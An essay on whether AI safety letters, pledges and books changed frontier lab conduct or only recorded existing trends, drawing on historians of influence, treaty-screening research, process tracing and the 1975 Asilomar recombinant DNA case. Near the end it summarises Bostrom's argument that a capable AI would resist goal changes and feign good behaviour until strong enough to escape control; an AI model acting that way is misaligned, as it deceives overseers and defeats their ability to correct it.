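# Whether AI safety statements and books influenced laboratory behaviour or recorded existing trends

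## How to tell a text's influence from a trend it records

People who worry about the dangers of artificial intelligence have often tried to change how companies build it through books, lists of principles and open letters. They have also pressed companies to make promises to governments and adopt written safety policies. When a company later behaves more cautiously, commentators tend to credit the text. Sometimes they are right, but in other cases the company was already cautious, or became so because of a rival, an accident, its own staff or a new law, and the text only recorded this.

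The companies in question are frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general AI models. People in the field also call them laboratories, or labs.

The texts differ in who writes them and whom they bind. A book's author has no power over a lab, so the difficulty is finding anyone there who acted on the book. Principles and open letters are signed by some people who run labs and many who do not. Companies themselves make promises to governments and write their own policies. The best known of these are frontier safety policies, which are published rules on which dangerous abilities in a model call for which safeguards. The managers who write a company's policy also decide what the lab does, so the policy may only record a decision they had already made.

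### Four explanations for a change that follows a text

Suppose an open letter comes out in March and a lab adds a safeguard in June. At least four accounts fit those dates.

A text influenced a lab's conduct if, without the text, that conduct would have been different or would have come later. Nobody can observe what the lab would have done without the text. Sociologists have long understood influence in a similar way. *Sur l'influence en histoire des idées* (Carvalho, 2023) cites a 1955 article by James March for the view that influence shows in the difference between the behaviour one would have predicted and the behaviour that followed. If a letter leads a lab to build a safeguard a year earlier than it would have anyway, the letter had influence, though perhaps less than its admirers suppose.

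A text records a trend when it states what its signatories already did or were about to do for other reasons. For example, a lab that already tests its models for dangerous abilities can sign a pledge to test them and keep it without changing its behaviour.

A common cause is an event or pressure that produces both the text and the change in conduct, so that the text seems to cause the change. Suppose thieves steal a model in February, alarmed researchers write a letter in March asking for tighter security, and alarmed managers tighten security in June. The managers might have done the same without the letter, even though it came first and they made the change the researchers wanted.

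Screening occurs with texts that companies sign. Companies that already comply with a promise are more likely to sign it, so high compliance among signatories doesn't show that signing changed their behaviour. Screening resembles recording an existing trend, and the same promise can do both, but screening explains why signatories look better than companies that didn't sign.

Distinguishing a text's influence from an existing trend requires a baseline, meaning what a lab did before the text or would have done without it. Researchers who scored companies on their promises to the White House, for instance, had no baseline for comparison. The previous year's conduct is only a rough baseline if that conduct was already changing. If a lab had published more safety tests every year for five years, another rise would be expected in the sixth year even without the text, and only an increase beyond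 that should be credited to the text.

A company may also adopt a text as formal policy for outside audiences while its daily work goes on unchanged, which sociologists call decoupling. John Meyer and Brian Rowan gave the classic account in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). They argued that organisations such as schools and hospitals come under pressure to have the offices and procedures that outsiders regard as proper. Having them brings legitimacy, which brings money and support. But the procedures often interfere with the work or conflict with one another, so the organisation keeps the formal structure on display, lets staff work as they usually do, and avoids inspections that would expose the difference. Nobody need be lying, and both staff and outsiders rely on an assumption of good faith.

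A published safety policy is weak evidence of what an AI lab does, because it is likely to reflect what the lab wants outsiders to see. Evidence of the lab's conduct has to come from other sources, such as budgets, release dates, or models that it held back to its own disadvantage.

### Why resemblance is weak evidence

In 1895 the German jurist Georg Jellinek argued that the French Declaration of the Rights of Man of 1789 derived essentially from the bills of rights of the American states. He set passages from it beside Virginia's declaration of 1776 and pointed to the similarities. Émile Boutmy, a French political scientist, replied in 1902 that its sources lay just as much in the French Enlightenment, above all in Rousseau's *Social Contract*. According to Carvalho, neither man defined influence, both inferred it from similarities between the texts, and each arrived at an origin that flattered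 his own country (Jellinek traced the American bills back to the Protestant Reformation, and so to Germany). Later historians have found that the declaration was made of many compromises and had no single source.

The English historian Quentin Skinner proposed a stricter standard in 1969. He thought most claims of influence purely mythological, though he did not think the concept empty. Before saying that an earlier writer A influenced a later writer B, a historian should in his view establish three things, which Carvalho sets out as follows:

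1. B studied A's works, and the two doctrines are genuinely similar.
2. B could not have found the doctrine in any writer other than A.
3. The similarity is very unlikely to be chance, which means that B could not have worked out the doctrine independently.

Skinner's conditions for proving influence are hard to meet. Generations of scholars had accepted that Thomas Hobbes influenced John Locke. Skinner replied that nobody had shown that Locke studied Hobbes, that their ideas were similar enough, or that Locke had no other source. He also admitted that historians may never be able to rule out independent invention. Another historian, Francis Oakley, objected that such a strict standard is paralysing. He has a point, because a test that no real case can pass cannot separate good claims from bad ones.

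The conditions still make sense if a lab's practice replaces B's doctrine. Somebody with authority at the lab must have read the letter, and the new practice must resemble what its signatories wanted. Nobody else, such as a regulator, a rival or the lab's own safety staff, can have suggested it, and the lab must not have been going to think of it independently. The lack of other sources will be the hardest condition to show, because the field is small and the people who write the letters often know or have worked with the people who run the labs.

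Carvalho offers a case that he thinks does pass a demanding test. In 1767 Catherine II of Russia issued the *Nakaz*, her instruction to a commission drafting a new code of laws. At least 245 of its 526 articles come from Montesquieu, mostly from *The Spirit of the Laws*, which Catherine had read in 1754 and went back to in 1765 to write the *Nakaz*. She admitted in a letter to the philosopher d'Alembert that she had plundered Montesquieu without naming him, though the admission did her no credit as an author.

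Even so, the case shows only where the words of the *Nakaz* came from. It does not establish whether Catherine governed Russia differently because of Montesquieu, and Carvalho himself observes that she read him for her own purposes, not his. Likewise, if a lab copied whole sentences from an open letter into its safety policy, that would show that the letter influenced the policy, but it would remain uncertain whether the letter changed the lab's conduct.

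*The Limits of Historical Explanations* (Skinner, 1966) urges caution even about acknowledged influence, which most people would find more convincing than a resemblance. When a statesman or philosopher says that a predecessor influenced him, the historian learns only that he said so, and perhaps that he believed it. He may have picked up the ideas from intermediaries and named the famous source because the connection was flattering. He may have wanted to hide a duller source, or to make a dangerous commitment seem harmless by citing a respectable name. Skinner concluded that historians have no procedure for turning such testimony into evidence of actual influence, and that claims of influence are never more than a bet or a guess.

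A chief executive who credits a celebrated book for a decision that also had commercial reasons could easily have the motives on Skinner's list. But Skinner's conclusion is harder to accept in full, because some testimony deserves more weight than a speech, even if it never amounts to proof. This includes testimony that disadvantages the witness, dates from before there was anything to gain by it, or appears in a private note that its writer never expected to be published.

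Skinner also observed that people in similar situations, with similar interests, tend to use similar language, so a pattern that looks like influence may be an illusion. This is the common-cause explanation applied to words. He also rejected the vaguer claim that an earlier work supplied only echoes or a certain atmosphere. When the resemblance is that loose, many other works share it, and the historian has no reason to pick out one. Anyone who says that a book "changed the conversation" about AI needs to answer this objection.

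### Whether books made the French Revolution

The largest test of claims about a text's influence is the argument over the Enlightenment's role in the French Revolution. Daniel Mornet framed the debate in 1933 with *Les Origines intellectuelles de la Révolution française*. He allowed for social and political causes, but described ideas as spreading fairly simply from the books of Voltaire and the Encyclopedists to educated opinion, and from there to the revolutionaries.

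One difficulty came from Mornet's own earlier research. He had searched catalogues of private libraries, mostly printed for auctions around Paris between 1750 and 1780, and found only one copy of *The Social Contract*. If hardly anyone owned the book, its arguments cannot have spread through its readers, at least not in those years.

Robert Darnton, an American historian of the book trade, studied what people in France read in the two decades before the Revolution. Using the archives of a Swiss publisher, he listed 720 forbidden titles, which he believed covered nearly all the underground literature of the period, and ranked them by popularity. His count of which books sold replaced guesses about which ones mattered. He published the work in 1995 as *The Forbidden Best-Sellers of Pre-Revolutionary France*, according to an essay in The New York Review of Books.

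The French historian Roger Chartier doubted that sales counts could settle much about a text's influence. In *The Cultural Origins of the French Revolution* (1991), he looked for the conditions that made the Revolution possible by making it conceivable, and he found many of them outside books. Darnton described several of Chartier's arguments in a review in The New York Review of Books in October 1991. One was that sales figures for libels against the monarchy do not show how anyone read them. Another was that the attack on the Church after 1789 followed a century of slow change, visible in fewer Masses for the dead, fewer religious vocations, more secular publishing and the beginnings of widespread contraception. Much of that change would have happened whatever Voltaire wrote. On this view, the Enlightenment and the Revolution share causes because both belong to one long process.

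In Darnton's paraphrase, Chartier dismisses the Enlightenment as an invention of the French revolutionaries, who needed an intellectual pedigree to make the Revolution legitimate. On this view, they chose their intellectual ancestors after the event, and that choice made certain books important.

Darnton thought this an exaggeration. He replied that people had recognised the Enlightenment as a movement before 1789 and that it had already influenced their thinking. But he also rejected the opposite extreme. The historian Keith Baker treated political language as the force driving events, and Darnton's review cited the peasant uprisings of 1789 as evidence against him. The deputies' decrees of August 4 did not destroy feudalism by themselves, since the peasants had made it unworkable in the villages and forced the deputies to revise the decrees several times. To a large extent, then, the most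 famous decrees of the Revolution recorded what the peasants had already done. Darnton's later book, *The Revolutionary Temper*, gives events a leading part. According to Harvard Magazine's *How Revolutions Happen* (2023), it follows how Parisians took in news of bad treaties and royal corruption through café talk, gossip and pamphlets, and how they came to hate despotism as a result.

Neither man won outright, and their positions are mostly compatible. Chartier gives anyone studying AI labs a reason to distrust late testimony. A lab that has become cautious may want to trace its caution to a respected source, and a movement that wanted caution will want credit for it. Both will then find a book or a letter that foretold the change. A remark that a text mattered is therefore stronger evidence if the speaker made it before the change than if it comes from an anniversary article.

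### Whether treaties constrain or screen

A promise may be kept without having changed behaviour, a problem political scientists know from international law. States generally comply with the treaties they sign. In 1996 George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that this is weak evidence that treaties influence states, because a government considers its future compliance when deciding whether to sign. It may sign only treaties that require little change from what it would have done anyway.

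Von Stein (2005) tested this idea in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, using Article VIII of the treaty that founded the International Monetary Fund (IMF). A state that accepts the article agrees, among other things, to let its residents exchange currency freely for current international payments. The data cover up to 133 states from 1967 to 1997, with one observation per state per year. States that had signed restricted such payments in 350 of 1,354 observations (26%), compared with 1,326 of 1,746 (76%) for states that had not signed. These figures alone do not show that signing removes about two thirds of the restrictions.

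The timing undermines that conclusion. Von Stein found that, among states that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% about four years before signature. In those four years, future signatories' behaviour was statistically indistinguishable from that of states that had already signed. IMF officials contributed to this pattern, since they usually urged a government to sign only after it had reduced or removed its restrictions.

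To explain the fallacy, von Stein imagines a medical trial in which people choose whether to take a drug. The sick take it and the healthy decline, so doctors can't learn the drug's effect by comparing the two groups. With safety promises, the bias probably runs in the other direction, because labs that already act safely are more likely to make them.

Researchers can correct for measurable differences between governments. Beth Simmons did so in 2000 and still found signatories up to 27% less likely to impose restrictions. But governments also differ in ways nobody can measure, such as how much they care about sound economic policy or their standing with the IMF, and those that care will both sign and comply. When von Stein used a statistical model that allowed for such hidden traits, signing itself appeared to have little effect.

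Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen and constrain, so evidence of screening does not show that the commitment has no effect. They also criticized the statistical model for its strong assumptions. They instead used matching, which compares signatories with non-signatories that resemble them in measured respects, and found statistically significant effects close to Simmons's original estimate.

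The choice between the methods depends on what one assumes about unmeasured traits. Matching balances the groups only on traits the researcher has measured, so it cannot by itself rule out hidden motives as the explanation. The rival model accounts for hidden motives, but it relies on assumptions about their statistical distribution that nobody can check directly. Effects may also differ from treaty to treaty. *Guest Post by Yon Lupu*, a note for the *American Journal of Political Science*, reports that ratifying the United Nations convention on discrimination against women appears to have improved women's political, economic and social rights, but that ratifying the covenant on civil and political rights or the convention against torture had no significant effect on violent practices such as torture and extrajudicial killing.

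Change that comes before a signature often shows that the signature did nothing, but sometimes the prospect of signing caused the change. A government may lift restrictions it would otherwise have kept because it wants to qualify for signing a treaty. By the definition of influence given above, the treaty then influenced its conduct years in advance. Similarly, a lab could build a safeguard in the months before a summit so as to have something to announce there. To distinguish this from a case where the summit statement only recorded an existing trend, one has to know why the lab built the safeguard, which can't be determined from the dates alone.

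### Process tracing

Two competent teams disagreed despite having thirty years of data on 133 states. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so statistical comparison will settle even less about them. For single cases, social scientists use process tracing, which tests a causal claim by looking for the evidence that each step of the claimed chain would leave. If a letter led a lab to pause its work, then somebody with authority read the letter, argued for a pause and won the argument, and the lab stopped. Each step should leave evidence, such as an email, meeting notes or an idle computing cluster.

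In *Understanding Process Tracing*, the political scientist Collier (2011) argues that researchers should start by describing the situation well at a series of moments, and only then look for causes. He sets out four tests for evidence about causes, adapted from Stephen Van Evera and Andrew Bennett. The tests differ in whether passing is necessary for accepting the claim, sufficient for it, both or neither. The table below applies them to the claim that a letter caused a lab to pause.

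| Test | If the claim passes | If the claim fails | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw-in-the-wind (neither necessary nor sufficient) | The claim becomes a little more plausible | The claim becomes a little less plausible | A manager praised the letter in public |
| Hoop (necessary) | The claim survives, without confirmation | The claim is out | The people who decided knew of the letter before they decided |
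| Smoking-gun (sufficient) | The claim has strong confirmation | The claim weakens somewhat but survives | Minutes of the deciding meeting give the letter as the reason |
| Doubly decisive (both) | The claim stands and its rivals fall | The claim is out | Rare as a single item; usually several tests in combination |

Collier illustrates the tests with "Silver Blaze", a Sherlock Holmes story in which a racehorse trainer named Straker is found dead and the horse has vanished. The guard dog did nothing in the night, which is straw-in-the-wind evidence that the visitor was someone it knew. The prime suspect, an outsider called Simpson, passes one hoop test because he had a possible weapon. He fails another because someone had drugged the stable boy with opium hidden in curried mutton, and only a member of Straker's household could have put it there. The mutton is also smoking-gun evidence that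 the plot began in that household. Straker could not have shattered his own skull, which leaves the horse, and Holmes concludes that it kicked him. The direct clues against the horse are mostly weak, and Holmes identifies it as the killer largely by eliminating everyone else.

Elimination works in a detective story because the author limits the suspects, but a researcher studying a lab can't be sure of having considered every cause. After ruling out competition, law and staff pressure as explanations for a pause, the researcher might credit an open letter when the cause was a late shipment of chips. Collier also warns against treating the categories of evidence as rigid. The odd surgical knife in Straker's possession is a smoking gun if such knives are very unusual, and only a straw in the wind if they are not. Similarly, minutes that name an open letter are weak evidence of its influence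 if the lab's managers cite outside critics in every document they write.

Changes that a text didn't ask for can also be evidence of its influence. If a letter persuaded a lab, the lab should have changed things the letter never mentioned, such as whom it hires or what its safety staff may veto. A lab that changed only the one item outsiders were watching may be decoupling, which means adopting a policy for appearance without changing how it works.

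In a 2019 addendum to the article, Collier accepts two improvements by other scholars. Sherry Zaks had pointed out that rival explanations do not always exclude one another. For example, a letter and an incident can both contribute to a pause. Macartan Humphreys and Alan Jacobs had used Bayes' rule to replace the yes-or-no categories with degrees of probability.

### An invented example with numbers

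Bayes' rule says how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. Take the probability of an explanation before the evidence, called the prior. Multiply it by the likelihood, which is the probability of finding that evidence if the explanation is true. Do the same for every rival explanation, add up the products, and divide each product by the total. For a claim of influence and a memo as the evidence:

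P(influence | memo) = P(memo | influence) × P(influence) ÷ P(memo)

Here P(memo) is the total of the products.

This example and its numbers are invented and do not describe the training pauses of 2026. Researchers publish a letter asking labs to stop training new models for three months. Five weeks later, one lab pauses. It had signed nothing, so screening does not apply. Before looking at any documents, an investigator assigns a 20% chance to influence, including the possibility that the letter only brought the pause forward. The investigator assigns 30% to recording, meaning that the lab had already scheduled the pause to repair its equipment, and 50% to a common cause, meaning that a theft of model files the previous month had frightened both the letter's signatories and the lab's managers.

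The investigator then finds a memo that a senior manager wrote to colleagues two days before the pause, naming the letter as a reason for it. If the letter caused the pause, the investigator puts the chance of finding such a memo at 60%, since people do not write everything down. If the lab had scheduled the pause anyway, the investigator puts it at 5%, because a manager might still mention the letter as a supporting argument. If the theft was the cause, the estimate is 10%.

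| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood of the memo | Product | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.120 | 65% |
| Recording | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.015 | 8% |
| Common cause | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.050 | 27% |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.185 | 100% |

The memo raises the probability that the letter had an influence from 20% to 65%, which still leaves about one chance in three that it made no difference.

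If the investigator had no memo, only a speech after the pause in which the lab's chief executive thanked the letter's signatories, the evidence for influence would be weak. The chance of such a speech might be 70% if the letter had moved the executive and 50% under either rival explanation, since an executive it had not moved might still thank the signatories for the sake of good relations. The products are now 0.14, 0.15 and 0.25, so the probability of influence rises from 20% to only 26%. This supports Skinner's distrust of testimony, because the speech was nearly as likely without the influence as with it.

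The absence of such a memo is also evidence, but only if someone has looked for one. If the investigator has read all the lab's papers on the decision and found none, the likelihoods are 40%, 95% and 90%, and the probability of influence falls to about 10%. If the lab has kept its papers private, the absence of a memo is not evidence either way.

Collier's categories are extreme cases of the same calculation. In a hoop test, the evidence is almost certain to exist if the claim is true, so its absence counts heavily against the claim. In a smoking-gun test, the evidence is very unlikely to exist unless the claim is true.

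The method's weakness is that its result depends on its inputs. Someone who started with a 5% prior for influence, and divided the rest between the rival explanations in the same proportion as before, would finish at 28% after reading the same memo. An investigator also can't count the same evidence twice, so if the chief executive's speechwriter worked from the memo, the speech adds almost nothing to it. The arithmetic does help two people who disagree over whether a letter mattered find out whether they started from different priors or read the memo differently.

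### Questions for any case

Few real cases come with a convenient memo, and the evidence is often too thin to justify precise probabilities. The same reasoning can still be applied without them, as a short list of questions anyone can ask about a text and a lab.

1. What did the writers or signatories ask for? A request for "responsible development" fits almost any conduct, so nobody can show that a lab granted it. A request to stop a named activity by a named date is one that a lab can visibly refuse.
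2. What was the baseline? This covers the lab's conduct before the text and the direction in which that conduct was already moving.
3. What changed, and when? The answer has to come from what the lab did, because a new policy document may be a case of decoupling. A change that came before the text points to recording, unless the lab was preparing for a text it knew was on its way.
4. What else could explain the change? Competition, incidents, staff pressure and law are the usual candidates, and some of them may have produced the text too.
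5. Who says that the text mattered, when did they first say it, and what do they gain by saying so?

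## The 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA

In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre on the Californian coast and agreed on safety rules for experiments with recombinant DNA. People who write about AI safety often treat the meeting as a precedent. Grace (2015) studied it in *The Asilomar Conference* for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, to see what people preparing for advanced AI could learn from it. In 2017 AI researchers held their own conference at the same site. Historians still dispute what the 1975 meeting achieved, but its unusually full records make it a good first case for the questions above.

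### What biologists did before the letter

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. They usually put it into a bacterium, which copies it as it multiplies. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to join bacterial DNA to DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His student Janet Mertz planned to put the joined DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. She described the plan at a course that June, and the instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) reports that Berg consulted other colleagues and by the autumn had postponed putting the DNA into bacteria. The next year Mertz found a much easier way to join DNA and used it to make the hybrid molecules. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi,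 2025) recounts that she then destroyed them instead of putting them into bacteria.

Berg's laboratory had therefore given up its most worrying experiment more than two years before Berg asked anyone else to do so. For that laboratory, the 1974 letter recorded existing conduct. Elsewhere, recombinant DNA work was expanding. In 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) combined plasmids (small rings of bacterial DNA) that carried antibiotic resistance, and *E. coli* copied the result. With John Morrow, another of Berg's students, they then did the same with frog DNA. The work had become easy, and other groups were planning more of it.

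### The 1974 letter and the pause

Biologists who heard Boyer's results at a conference in June 1973 asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the academy put Berg in charge of a committee. Its letter appeared in *Science* on July 26, 1974. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to put off two types of experiment until someone had assessed the hazards better or found ways to stop the molecules spreading:

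1. making plasmids that could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to produce toxins;
2. joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself, such as a plasmid.

The eleven signatories also urged colleagues to think carefully before joining animal DNA to bacterial DNA. They asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, to consider setting up a committee to write guidelines. They also called for an international meeting early in 1975. They conceded that they were acting on potential risks and had few data.

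Anyone in the field could tell whether a planned experiment was on the list. Signing was also a sacrifice for some, including Boyer and Cohen, whose plasmid work was close to the first type of experiment listed.

The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the pause as "universally observed", and Grace agrees. Nobody can prove that every laboratory complied, but there is direct evidence that the letter stopped work. A month after it appeared, Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, sent the signatories a 16-page memorandum and distributed hundreds of copies to other biologists. In the passage Fredrickson quotes, Curtiss pledged to stop his current experiments of the first type and not to begin any of the second.

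Curtiss had not signed the letter, so screening cannot explain his decision. He used the letter's two categories, and he gave up work in progress before he could have known that the letter would become famous. He wanted even tighter restrictions, so he may already have been uneasy, but he stopped only when the letter came out. His decision is close to what Collier would call smoking-gun evidence that the letter influenced behaviour.

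The Medical Research Council, a British government funder, effectively banned the experiments on the list. A laboratory accident is a plausible rival explanation for the ban. Peterson (2010) points out in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* that smallpox had escaped from a London laboratory in March 1973 and killed two people. The accident probably made British officials more willing to act, but it had nothing to do with recombinant DNA and does not explain why they banned these particular experiments.

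### Containment matched to risk

Berg drew up the final list of invitations to the conference, which ran from February 24 to 27, 1975. Some participants were reluctant to call any experiment hazardous because they feared this would make the pause permanent. Others thought governments would ban the research if scientists seemed careless. Berg later recalled that the debate changed direction when someone suggested estimating the risk of each type of experiment and setting precautions to match. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, proposed adding biological containment, which meant breeding bacteria, viruses and plasmids that could not survive outside a laboratory.

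The final statement had four levels, which Peterson sets out in detail. Each level includes the precautions of the levels below it.

| Containment | Typical experiments | Main precautions added |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Joining DNA from species that do not ordinarily exchange genes | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that creates aerosols |
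| Moderate | Using DNA from primates, or purified DNA from viruses that do not cause cancer | Gloves, air pressure kept below that outside, weakened host organisms |
| High | Some work with highly dangerous organisms | Airlocks, showers and changes of clothing, filtered or incinerated exhaust air, rigorously tested hosts |

Participants also agreed that nobody should yet attempt certain experiments, even in the best facilities available.

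Part of this scheme recorded what laboratories were already doing. The National Cancer Institute had three levels of precaution for work with tumour viruses, and the conference's working group on viruses proposed extending them. In the 1960s biologists had handled viruses on open benches and pipetted cultures by mouth through a cotton plug. By the early 1970s, Yi notes, worry about cancer viruses had led most scientists to give up mouth pipetting and begin building safer laboratories for virus research. The stricter levels were much more demanding for people who worked with ordinary animal DNA, many of whom had little training in handling germs. High-containment laboratories were so scarce and expensive that assigning an experiment to one could amount to a ban.

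On the last morning Berg asked for a show of hands on the statement as a whole, and only four or five people opposed it. Two of them, Cohen and James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had signed the letter calling for the pause.

### How research money made the rules binding

The next day, a new NIH advisory committee of the kind the letter had requested met for the first time and adopted the conference's provisional statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. NIH had no legal power to regulate research, and its authority covered only its own staff and holders of its grants or contracts. But it funded a large share of American molecular biology, and it made compliance a condition of funding. It had too few staff to check compliance itself, so it relied on committees at the universities.

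The funding condition applied even to people who had voted no, so screening explains little of the compliance that followed. NIH had already tried relying on promises instead. From 1972 it shared certain hybrid viruses only with outside researchers who signed a memorandum about precautions, and Fredrickson records that a number of them did not keep to it.

The drafting history suggests that NIH would have written weaker rules without the conference. In the summer of 1975 its committee produced a draft that many biologists thought weaker than the Asilomar statement. Berg and others who had been at the conference objected, and 48 biologists signed a letter of protest. The committee tightened the draft in December, and NIH issued the guidelines in June 1976. The critics could hold the committee to the text agreed at Asilomar, and the final rules were stricter as a result. However, some of the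 more cautious members had missed the meeting that adopted the weak draft, so the committee might have settled on stricter rules than that draft even without outside pressure.

Fredrickson, who became director of NIH in July 1975, later recalled a warning that scientists were "close to mutiny waiting for the Guidelines". They would have had little reason to rebel if the restrictions had matched what they already wanted to do.

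### Companies and the later loosening of the rules

The guidelines did not bind companies that took no federal money, and commercial interest in the technique was growing quickly. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's methods in November 1974, during the pause. In April 1976 Boyer co-founded Genentech, which set out to make bacteria produce human insulin.

Genentech's early work took place in Boyer's university laboratory, where cloning the natural human gene would have required the highest level of containment. Boyer had outside chemists build an artificial gene instead, which avoided the guidelines' restrictions on natural DNA. One of those scientists, Arthur Riggs, recalled that the controversy "actually influenced a change in the plan". This counts as influence under the definition used here, even though the company changed its method to avoid the rules.

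Some university scientists took the rules lightly too. Early in 1977 a researcher in another UCSF laboratory cloned rat insulin genes in a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified. The team learned of the breach on February 4 and kept working with the clones for a time before destroying them. Yi cites an observer in Boyer's laboratory who found it "almost chic not to know the NIH rules" among the young scientists there. This is some evidence of a decoupling of practice from the rules, at least in laboratories racing for a valuable product.

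Officials closed part of the gap for companies. Joseph Califano, the US health secretary from 1977, had the Food and Drug Administration announce that it would approve products made with recombinant DNA only if their developers had followed the guidelines. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) describes how Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted all recombinant DNA research for three months in 1976 and appointed a board of citizens, which recommended going beyond the NIH rules. Dozens of nearby towns later passed their own rules, mostly in response to biotechnology companies.

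NIH did not substantially relax its guidelines until the end of 1978. By then scientists had held several workshops on the risks and concluded that the worst fears were unfounded. They had also bred weakened host bacteria and learned that bacteria lack the machinery to use most natural animal genes. Scheffler connects the loosening of federal rules with the Reagan administration's pro-business policies. Those policies may explain later changes, but the first relaxation came two years before Reagan took office. By 2015, according to Grace, the guidelines placed few constraints on research.

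### Whether scientists were restraining or protecting themselves

In the favourable account, scientists gave up promising work to protect the public. Powledge (1976) took this view in *The Genetic Engineers Still Await Guidlines* a year after the conference, describing highly competitive scientists who had agreed almost unanimously to severe restrictions on their own research. Peterson finds broad agreement that the biologists who proposed the pause were unusually forward-looking.

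Critics argue that the scientists were trying to prevent legislation and keep awkward questions out of the discussion. Susan Wright argues that the conference set the pattern for later policy by treating the issues as technical ones for biomedical researchers to settle. Her book *Molecular Politics* follows the interest groups that competed to control the technology in the United States and Britain. The sociologist Sheldon Krimsky, who sat on the Cambridge citizens' board, pointed to what the organisers had excluded. J. Benjamin Hurlbut, in a 2025 essay excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, argues that the conference's legacy is self-regulation rather than any specific rule. He thinks this approach can protect scientists' independence for a while but has ended up making the public distrust them.

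There is little sign of a threat from Congress before the 1974 letter, which weakens the case that scientists wrote it to head off legislation. A House subcommittee had published a report on genetic engineering in 1972, but Senator Edward Kennedy held his first hearing on the subject on April 22, 1975 (Senate Labor and Public Welfare Committee, *Genetic engineering 1975*, 1975), nine months after the letter and two months after the conference. Berg had also shelved his own experiment in 1971 under pressure from another biologist. The dates of the hearings do not support the claim in Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* that Congress was preparing strict rules while the conference was meeting.

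The critics have a better case about the conference itself, because people can act on a threat they only expect. On the second day the geneticist Joshua Lederberg said he worried that the proposed rules might end up "crystallizing into legislation". On the third evening a panel of lawyers told the participants that government would insist on a say, that scientists could be liable for harm, and that the secretary of labor might gain authority over their laboratories. Fredrickson writes that this strengthened the participants' resolve to show that they could finish the job themselves. They voted the next morning. Fredrickson later issued the guidelines as an official and had reason to present the conference in a good light, so his admission carries some weight. The fear of outside control helps to explain why so many people voted yes, but it explains less about the content of the rules, because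 the working groups had begun drafting in November.

The charge best fits the following years. Newspapers had paid little attention to recombinant DNA before Asilomar, but Time's *DOOMSDAY* describes a burst of frightening headlines afterwards. After NIH issued its guidelines, Kennedy wrote to the agency that he wanted them applied in "all sectors of the research community". Members of Congress introduced several bills, scientists including Cohen campaigned against legislation, and none of the bills passed. Legislative pressure is a poor explanation for the letter and the conference, because they helped create it.

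There is direct evidence that the organisers narrowed the questions, regardless of when Congress became involved. David Baltimore, who opened the conference, ruled out discussion of military uses and the genetic engineering of humans. On the third day participants received an open letter from Science for the People, a group of left-wing scientists, asking for public participation in the decisions, but they never formally discussed it. A wider agenda might well have made agreement impossible in four days, but biologists had no special authority on the questions the organisers set aside.

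The two accounts are compatible. Scientists did hold back from experiments they wanted to do, and they also kept control of which risks counted.

### Why this influence left evidence

In 1974 only a small network of laboratories did this work, and they depended on one another for materials, so a historian can trace the letter's request from one laboratory to the next. Boyer's laboratory, for instance, gave Berg's the enzyme that made joining DNA easy. When the biologist Maxine Singer ordered similar enzymes that summer, the supplier enclosed a notice that they were not for use in the experiments listed in the letter.

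As the field's main funder, NIH was able to apply the rules to a large part of it on February 28, 1975, so it is possible to compare conduct before and after that date. The comparison is informative because the signatories had named particular experiments.

Outsiders could also observe much of the compliance. Biologists get credit for a discovery by publishing it, so a forbidden experiment was of little use if it had to stay secret. The insulin team at UCSF reported in a paper that it had used an approved plasmid. The claim later drew suspicion because the team had finished the experiment only three weeks after NIH certified that plasmid.

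## Two books: Superintelligence (2014) and If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies (2025)

Unlike the Asilomar rules, a book has no funder to enforce it, so it can change a laboratory only through readers who run one or are about to start one. Elon Musk and Sam Altman both publicly recommended *Superintelligence* (2014), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, before they announced OpenAI in December 2015. The claim that the book helped bring about OpenAI is based on that sequence.

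Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published a blunter version of the argument in 2025. By then the laboratories were large businesses, and some of the people running them had known the argument for a decade.

### What Bostrom argued

Bostrom used "superintelligence" to mean an intellect far better than people at nearly everything. He argued that people could infer little about a machine's goals from its intelligence, since a very capable system could pursue an aim that no person would think worthwhile. Whatever the aim, the system would usually do better at it by staying switched on, acquiring resources and preventing anyone from changing its goals. While it was weak, such a system would have reason to pretend to be well behaved until it was strong enough not to need to. If its abilities then grew quickly, it could gain a lead that nobody could reverse, so people would have to learn to control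 such a system before they built one.

Bostrom's advice was less definite. He wanted more research on control, warned that developers in a race would neglect safety, and held that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2015), in an essay also called *Superintelligence*, took him to favour heavy regulation, perhaps with the work restricted to a small group of government-approved researchers. Goertzel disagreed with much of the book and may have made its advice sound more definite than it was. On either reading, Bostrom did not tell anyone to start another laboratory.

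### What Musk and Altman believed before 2015

In early August 2014, a month after Superintelligence came out in Britain, Musk tweeted that it was worth reading and that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In January 2015 he gave $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, the kind of work Bostrom wanted.

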